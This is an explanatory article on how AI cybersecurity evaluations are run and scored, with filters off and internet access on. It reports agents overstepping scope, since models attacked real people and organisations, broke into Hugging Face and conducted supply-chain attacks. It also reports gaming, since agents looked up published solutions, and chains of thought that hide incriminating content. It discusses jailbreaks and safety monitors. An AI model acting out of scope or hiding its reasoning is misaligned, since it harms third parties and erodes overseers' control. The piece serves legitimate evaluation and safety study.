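# How AI evaluators test a model on a cybersecurity objective with internet access and safety filters disabled

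## What a cybersecurity evaluation of an AI model is

A cybersecurity evaluation of an AI model tests how well the model can attack computer systems. Evaluators give the model an offensive task, such as breaking into a practice network, and the kinds of tools a human attacker uses, then record how far it gets. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and private security firms run them too. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a program can help the program's maker repair it or help an attacker exploit it, so somebody has to decide who gets the model and with what protections.

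The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, moved on to short hacking exercises, and now builds simulated company networks, because it needed harder tests as the models improved. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models in late 2023 succeeded less than 9% of the time on exercises meant for a person with under a year's experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on exercises for experts.

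### One run, from objective to score

Evaluators test an agent, which is a model operating in a loop with tools, such as a command line (a text window for giving a computer instructions) or a browser, so that it can act over many steps. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a challenge to find a protected piece of data. The evaluators build the target, which may be one machine or many, and set up a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for the agent to work from. They write the objective in ordinary language, such as a request to retrieve a particular file from somewhere on the network. The model writes out some reasoning about where to begin and issues a command. Software called a scaffold executes the command and returns the output as text. The model then reasons about the output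 and issues another command, and this continues without human guidance. Many commands fail to make progress, and much of the skill is in noticing this and trying something else.

The run ends when the agent reaches the objective, stops trying or uses up its budget. Evaluators often set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt when it tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks. Evaluators then score the run. In the simplest case, a program checks whether the data the agent submitted matches the data the evaluators hid.

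Runs can take many hours. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median solve for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

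Evaluators learn much of what happened in a run afterwards, from the transcript, which records the model's reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned. The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers is called the chain of thought. Evaluators read transcripts because a score alone can mislead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool that uses a language model to search old transcripts. On one set of exercises, CAISI found four cases in which an OpenAI model had succeeded by looking up a published solution online, and an automatic scorer had counted each of them as a solve.

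A chain of thought can also help evaluators understand why an agent took a particular step, which is often unclear from the list of commands. But it is incomplete evidence and may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Flags, ranges and scope

Evaluators borrowed the short exercises from competitions for human hackers. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the competitor has to retrieve a flag hidden in a target system. The flag is typically a string of text with no other value, and retrieving it proves that the competitor got in. Cybench, a public benchmark that CAISI uses, consists of 40 such tasks from past contests.

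A CTF mostly tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of linked steps across many machines. To measure whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Evaluators repeat their runs because the same model can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in another. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same range. CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

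Finishing The Last Ones is weaker evidence of a model's attack capability than it seems, because nobody defends the network during the attack, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately included a workable route. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

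Two newer tests have no planted route for the model to find. AISI's Zero Energy, the range behind the running times above, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's aim as testing whether a model can find its own way into a network whose security design experts had reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The private testing firm Irregular relies less on simulation. Its FrontierCyber suite has the model attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and gives it what Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* calls "a verifiable security objective", with no known path to it.

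Hard cybersecurity tests do not stay hard for long. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and two models beat it the first time AISI tried them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The same has happened across the field. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford review on evaluations that were meant to last for years but on which models now reach top scores in months.

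Every task has a scope, which is the set of systems and methods it permits. An agent that attacks any other system or uses any other method has taken an out-of-scope action. In principle, agents may attack only the practice machines, but evaluators have not always written down every limit. In one evaluation in July 2026, AISI did not specifically tell its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) needed that instruction. Evaluators use the term "cheating" for any out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes to reach the objective by an unintended route, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

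### Who runs the tests and what the results decide

Developers usually test a model first and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Outside testers get access by agreement. CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and other firms, including Wiz and Vals AI, have been developing their own offensive benchmarks.

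US government testing of AI models has become harder for outsiders to examine. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But it did not publish the text, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted in September, so outsiders cannot check what result, if any, would count against a release. Much of the detailed public evidence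 now comes from AISI, the developers and private firms.

A company can use the results to decide how to secure a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties levels of dangerous capability to levels of protection. A model reaches the top cybersecurity level, Critical, if it can do either of the following without human help: find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that level for Astra, then unreleased. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it, the company paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements,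 restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3 with a Critical rating. Because of the rating, the release came with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and more monitoring of the model's tool use.

No single score determines a rating like this, and outside evaluations sometimes disagree. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group, and concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." AISI judged that its results, including those from its Zero Energy runs, supported the Critical rating. The two probably disagree partly because "hardened" meant real products in Irregular's test and a well-built imitation of a company network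 in AISI's.

### Three questions

Cybersecurity evaluations of AI models commonly address three questions. Capability is whether the model can perform a cybersecurity task, propensity is whether it will do things nobody asked for, and safeguard effectiveness is whether the released product's safeguards stop people from misusing it.

A model's capability may not predict how well its safeguards work or what it does without being asked. Kimi K3 scored well below the leading American models on capability, yet its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive work when AISI and CAISI asked for it. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also better guarded. OpenAI tested both with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for Sol. The evidence on Astra's unrequested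 behaviour conflicts. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But in AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The kind of run described above can answer only one of these questions, whether the model is able to carry out an attack. Evaluators tell the agent to attack, so the run cannot show whether it would have done so unprompted. They also switch off the safety filters, the safeguards that stop a model from doing harmful cyber work, to see the model's full ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

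In 2026, tests of this design became the main public evidence on whether models do things nobody asked them to do. In July, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with the filters off and open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents of their own. AISI never instructed its agents to deceive anyone, so the episode provides some evidence about propensity. But it had told them to attack something, and in a number of runs an error in the task led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

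## How the objective is set and scored

The error in AISI's July test was in the wording of the task. Before a run starts, a complete objective specifies the target, the goal state the agent must reach, the scope, the token or time budget, and the check for success. If any of these is vague, the result is hard to interpret.

In one challenge from Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the target is a physical phone running real apps. The agent starts with the access of an ordinary app that has no special permissions, and its goal is to copy a file out of the phone's Downloads folder. Irregular fixes the tools, information and budget in advance so that every model starts from the same position. It also hides a flag that the agent should obtain only by reaching the goal. It does not tell the agent which flaw to look for. Installing one more app or enabling one more service on the phone can open or close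 a route to the goal.

It is easy to leave the scope incomplete in an objective's prompt. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's July objective told agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet. Anthropic reported that none of the four prompts in the exercises where Claude models reached real systems stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search for the flag. In one of those exercises, Anthropic was later unsure whether the route its model had taken was an intended solution.

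### Four kinds of task

AISI's narrow tasks are its version of the capture-the-flag exercise and cover skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart). The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and now has 96. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the suite's four tiers, which are based on the experience a person would need: a technical background with little security knowledge, roughly one to three years in security, three to ten years, and more than ten.

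The builders of a narrow task know that a flaw exists and roughly how hard it is to exploit, and they can run many such tasks cheaply. But Irregular points out that a model may partly remember the answer if the flaw or its solution is already public. AISI keeps its own suite mostly private, but the top tier no longer separates the best models well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so the difference between that model's two reported scores is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

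A cyber range tests whether a model can sustain an attack. The machines in The Last Ones sit on four subnetworks, and the 32 steps form a chain, so an agent that gets stuck on one step may never show what it could do on the next. This happened on AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it at first, but AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. There are also few ranges, and AISI treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than comparisons across its narrow suite.

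Exploit-building benchmarks start later, after someone has found the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to produce a working exploit, which here means an attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have.

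ExploitGym counts a run as a success only if the model captures the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw. A second AI agent reads the transcript to judge whether the model used that flaw or an easier one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look nearly level by flags captured, at 226 and 210, but the gap widens to 157 and 120 when only exploits of the assigned flaw count. The flag count is closer to what an attacker would care about, since an attacker can use any flaw that works. The stricter count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

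The judge may also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human reviewers on 58 transcripts. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the humans every time, but the Claude judge wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated flaws. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so that model's total may be slightly too high. The target's configuration had a bigger effect. The main results came from software with standard defences turned off. When the researchers turned the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

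FrontierCyber combines finding a flaw with exploiting it, in real products such as phones, databases and image-processing software. A success against an up-to-date product is therefore unusually good evidence of real-world ability. (Irregular also includes some older versions with known flaws, and labels them separately.)

Because no flaw is planted, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how closely the code has already been examined and how many steps an attack would probably need, then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. These estimates are rough, as Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. The targets also change as their makers repair them and researchers publish new flaws, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the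 benchmark and at the same time. Results from June and September are not comparable even if the challenges are identical, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September.

### What the scores measure

The most common score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Evaluators also report pass@k, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in k attempts.

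A model's single-attempt pass rate can be far below its pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it instead always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest, both figures are 30%. On one of Irregular's other suites, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. Pass@k is more relevant when an attacker can easily retry, and the single-attempt rate matters more when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

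Both of these scores treat a near miss as a failure. On a range, evaluators can instead count the steps an agent completed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests, so its pass rate would be zero, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with Mythos Preview's 22. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for building exploits, similarly gives credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and taking full control of the program. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on it without reaching the final stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average.

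Irregular plants markers in real products so that it can give agents credit for partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a distinctive name on a phone, then ask the agent to attack through the browser, which has no legitimate way to see what else is installed. If the app's name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal.

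One weakness of partial scores is that the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

The last common measure converts success into human working time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates how long an expert would need for each narrow task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's results to calculate an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

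Evaluators can use time horizons to describe a trend across models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, implied 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

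The evaluation could not determine the task length at which the newest models start to fail, partly because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, the longest took 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For the newest models, the measured horizon is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate.

### How token budgets move the results

AISI calculated those horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It chose a low limit because, without one, the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. But horizons calculated with a low limit understate what the models can do.

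AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how the token budget affected success on private tasks from AISI and Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which works out to between five and six points per doubling. A developer who tested only at the lower budget might conclude that the model was well short of a dangerous threshold.

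A larger budget helps because long tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the smallest number of tokens any agent needed for a task rises with the time the task takes a person. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for judging the strongest models.

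Increasing the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the leading models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure probably involves extrapolation, because it exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for its tasks in May. Progress among models released over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

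Time limits work the same way. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per ExploitGym task instead of two. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with around 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The two-hour limit had therefore lowered Mythos Preview's score considerably while barely affecting Opus 4.6's.

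Evaluators also have to decide whether to use a budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state. Their tests were in other fields, such as software and medicine, but cyber tasks also take place in environments that keep their state, and an agent that starts over loses any foothold it had gained.

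Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve of performance against budget, which shows what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do.

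### Three successes against two

In spring 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. Ten runs per model are far too few to conclude that Mythos Preview was the better attacker.

A Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with an observed result. For n runs and an observed rate p, the limits of the 95% interval are

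(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 2 in 10, it is 0.283 ± 0.227, or about 6% to 51%. The two ranges mostly overlap. The models also had five successes in total, an odd number, so a difference of one was the smallest possible.

If two models' true success rates were 30% and 20%, an evaluator would need roughly 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI put the cost of a full-length cyber range run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that price, the comparison would cost around $25,000 per model.

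In its May post, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which would match the first Mythos Preview result. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. By August, according to CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the range.

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
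| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best closed model in CAISI's summary | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Even the improvement from 3 to 6 is not conclusive by itself. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was stronger. The evidence for a gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed model is more convincing. If the two were equally capable, a difference as large as 1 against 7 would arise only about 2% of the time. Kimi K3 also averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. Small samples are enough when differences are as large as these or those on Zero Energy.

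### Objectives that cannot be met

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the agent could have succeeded. Sometimes it could not, because the builders made a mistake in the setup, left something necessary out of the instructions, or based the task on a flaw that nobody can exploit. AISI's July error was similar, but in that case a permitted solution did exist.

An impossible task lowers every model's score, and evaluators may not notice. ExploitGym acknowledges this problem. Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents exploited the intended flaw in 239 of the 898 tasks, so at least those are possible. Some of the other 659 come from a collection of flaws with known exploits, but for many of them nobody has shown that an exploit exists. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full set and 66% of the tasks that some agent solved. Its success rate on the possible tasks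 is unknown but lies between those figures.

The same uncertainty applies to FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved. The models may have lacked the ability, or some of the products may have no flaw that makes the goal achievable. Irregular therefore judges a model on the whole suite and puts little weight on any single challenge.

Impossible tasks can also penalise good judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 had 7 successes on ExploitGym, against 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and transcripts showed that it often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. The benchmark counted these attempts as failures, which is fair only where the flaw was in fact exploitable.

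A broken task matters more when evaluators use the run as evidence of propensity. If no permitted route leads to the goal, an agent can only give up or go out of scope, and an agent that keeps trying will tend to go out of scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. This can't fully explain what happened in July, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Even so, the rate of rule-breaking on a broken task is a poor guide to behaviour on a sound one.

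Anthropic has deliberately added to its pre-release tests a capture-the-flag task that has no solution within the scope, so its evaluators know in advance that the right response is to stop. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The most direct check is for a person to complete the task that way before any model attempts it. Nobody can do this for an open objective against a current product, because there is no intended route.

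## What disabling the safety filters means and why evaluators do it

Evaluators who report testing a model with its safety filters off may have removed one safeguard or several. Developers protect a released model in at least four places, and published tests differ in which of these protections stay on.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A system prompt is text that the developer puts before every conversation. The one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds. A cyber classifier is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a softer version, in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request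 about hacking. Account-level monitoring examines many requests together. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that no single request would reveal.

Coding agents often have one more layer, a second model that checks proposed actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI calls its version auto-review, and Anthropic calls its version auto mode.

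### Who gets a model without them

AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, and it did so for its July 2026 tests. It lists no other safeguard as missing, and the models still had their alignment training.

OpenAI removed more safeguards in its own tests that month. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) described both as having "reduced cyber refusals" and running without its production classifiers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also ran without the company's usual system prompts and auto-review. "Reduced cyber refusals" could mean that OpenAI had changed the models' training, or only that no separate system was blocking requests.

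A developer can also supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such a model with classifiers disabled to estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. Comparing the result with the protected version also shows how much protection the filters add. But a helpful-only model has had different training from the released one, so its score may differ from what the released model would achieve if it stopped refusing. Charnock and colleagues also note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for help with a real cyberattack, and they suggest precautions such as temporary accounts and records of each user's activity.

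Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give outside evaluators the model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code also limits how far companies may store or analyse what the evaluators send and receive. This protects the test's independence but weakens the developer's account-level monitoring, so the evaluators have to monitor their own runs.

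Some customers also get reduced safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and Anthropic lifted its cyber safeguards for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic still retains their traffic for 30 days.

These programmes exist because filters block defenders as well as attackers. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team first tried to respond to the July break-in with a model from a leading American lab, but the model's cyber guardrails interfered. The team used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted users.

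### The argument for removing the filters

Evaluators usually justify disabling the safety filters on the grounds that a blocked attempt doesn't show what the model could have done. They also argue that safeguards may fail and somebody may steal or publish the weights, so people planning for those events need to know what the model can do when nothing blocks it. Evaluators add that they lose nothing by removing the filters, because they can test the safeguards separately.

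A safety filter can completely hide a model's abilities. With its classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. An evaluator who had tested only Fable 5 would have found it harmless and might have questioned whether it needed classifiers.

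Anthropic (2026) later checked what its production classifiers would have done in three incidents where Claude models had attacked real systems during tests without cyber safeguards. The classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all fired within the first 7,000 tokens of every transcript, in runs that lasted roughly 10 hours or more.

This is weak evidence that the classifiers can recognise an agent going out of scope. In those first 7,000 tokens they were reading the system prompt and the instructions, and Anthropic thinks they probably reacted to the description of an offensive exercise. Anthropic so had them score the models' actions alone as well. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have prevented the harm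 by preventing the test from running.

Auto mode was more selective. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's transcript looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying similar actions and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

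Evaluators have reason to remove only the filters that hide a model's ability, and a system prompt about staying within bounds may not hide it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the production version of Codex with its system prompt could cut the rate of these attacks to less than 1% of the rate with the generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models. If the production prompt doesn't change the score on the assigned task, evaluators have little reason to omit it. If it lowers the score, they can run the test with and without it.

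Evaluators can also add a filter based on the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices that Anthropic now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. One is to run a monitor that is given the scope and watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. In principle, such a monitor shouldn't lower the capability score much if it can distinguish actions inside the scope from those outside it, because the agent remains free to attack its assigned target.

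### Whether safeguards fail

It is hard to say how often a determined attacker would get past the best current classifiers. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours on Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of request. One of Anthropic's testing partners sent the model harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them.

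An intruder may be able to reach a model whose classifiers are already off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could reach models including Mythos Preview, which was running without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The missing filters covered biology, but the control over who could use the model failed, and restricted access to cyber models depends on the same kind of control.

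Theft of the weights would be worse, because it would remove every safeguard that runs outside the model. Anthropic decided this spring that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it has since reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

Planners need the unblocked score because safeguards can fail, but the score is not a forecast of harm. OpenAI uses its unblocked tests to work out which safeguards a model needs, and using a score measured with those safeguards already in place would be circular. Estimating how much damage ordinary users could do next month also requires knowing the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards.

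### Whether the two tests fit together

Developers also test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers prototypes of its protections before deploying them, so that the testers could attack the prototypes and suggest changes.

The results are hard to combine. Suppose a model completes an attack 90% of the time when nothing blocks it, and attackers get past its classifiers 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.9% chance of success per attempt. But this assumes that a jailbroken model performs as well as an unfiltered one, and that a long, difficult attack gets past the classifiers as often as a short, easy one.

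The second assumption is probably wrong. A long attack gives the classifiers many opportunities to intervene. If each turn had a 40% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, an attack would get through ten turns unflagged only 0.6% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real flags are not independent and a real attacker would disguise the work. But Anthropic's own jailbreak results also suggest that the assumption is wrong. Its internal jailbreak test used mostly simple tasks, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

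Evaluators can test ability and safeguards separately, but multiplying the two results may overstate the risk from a guarded product. They would get a better estimate by having testers attempt a long, realistic attack against the product as sold and counting how many finish. Such a test would cost more, and its accuracy would depend on the testers' skill.

### The objection that nobody can use the tested version

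Evaluators usually test a model with its safety filters off to measure the upper limit of what it can do. One objection is that the public will never use the model in that form. AISI made a similar point after its July incident, when it said that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, but Anthropic also sells it without them, saying that it "likewise runs without cyber safeguards" for its partners. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported this alongside AISI's statement. AISI's wording is defensible if "commercially available" means available to any buyer, or if the configuration includes the open internet access and the offensive objective. But a Glasswing customer could also give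 the model internet access and an offensive objective.

In that case, protecting the public falls mostly to the customer. Anthropic vets the buyers, keeps their traffic for 30 days and expects them to use the model for defence. Anthropic also considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for security teams, because their defensive work can include attacking their own systems to find weak points.

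The number of such customers is growing. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme for vetted users, with no clear timeline. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams can now apply for advanced cyber capabilities through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which also covers the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A score measured with the filters off may fairly describe the product that approved customers use, but it is still a poor description of what everyone else gets.

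### Getting a model's best performance

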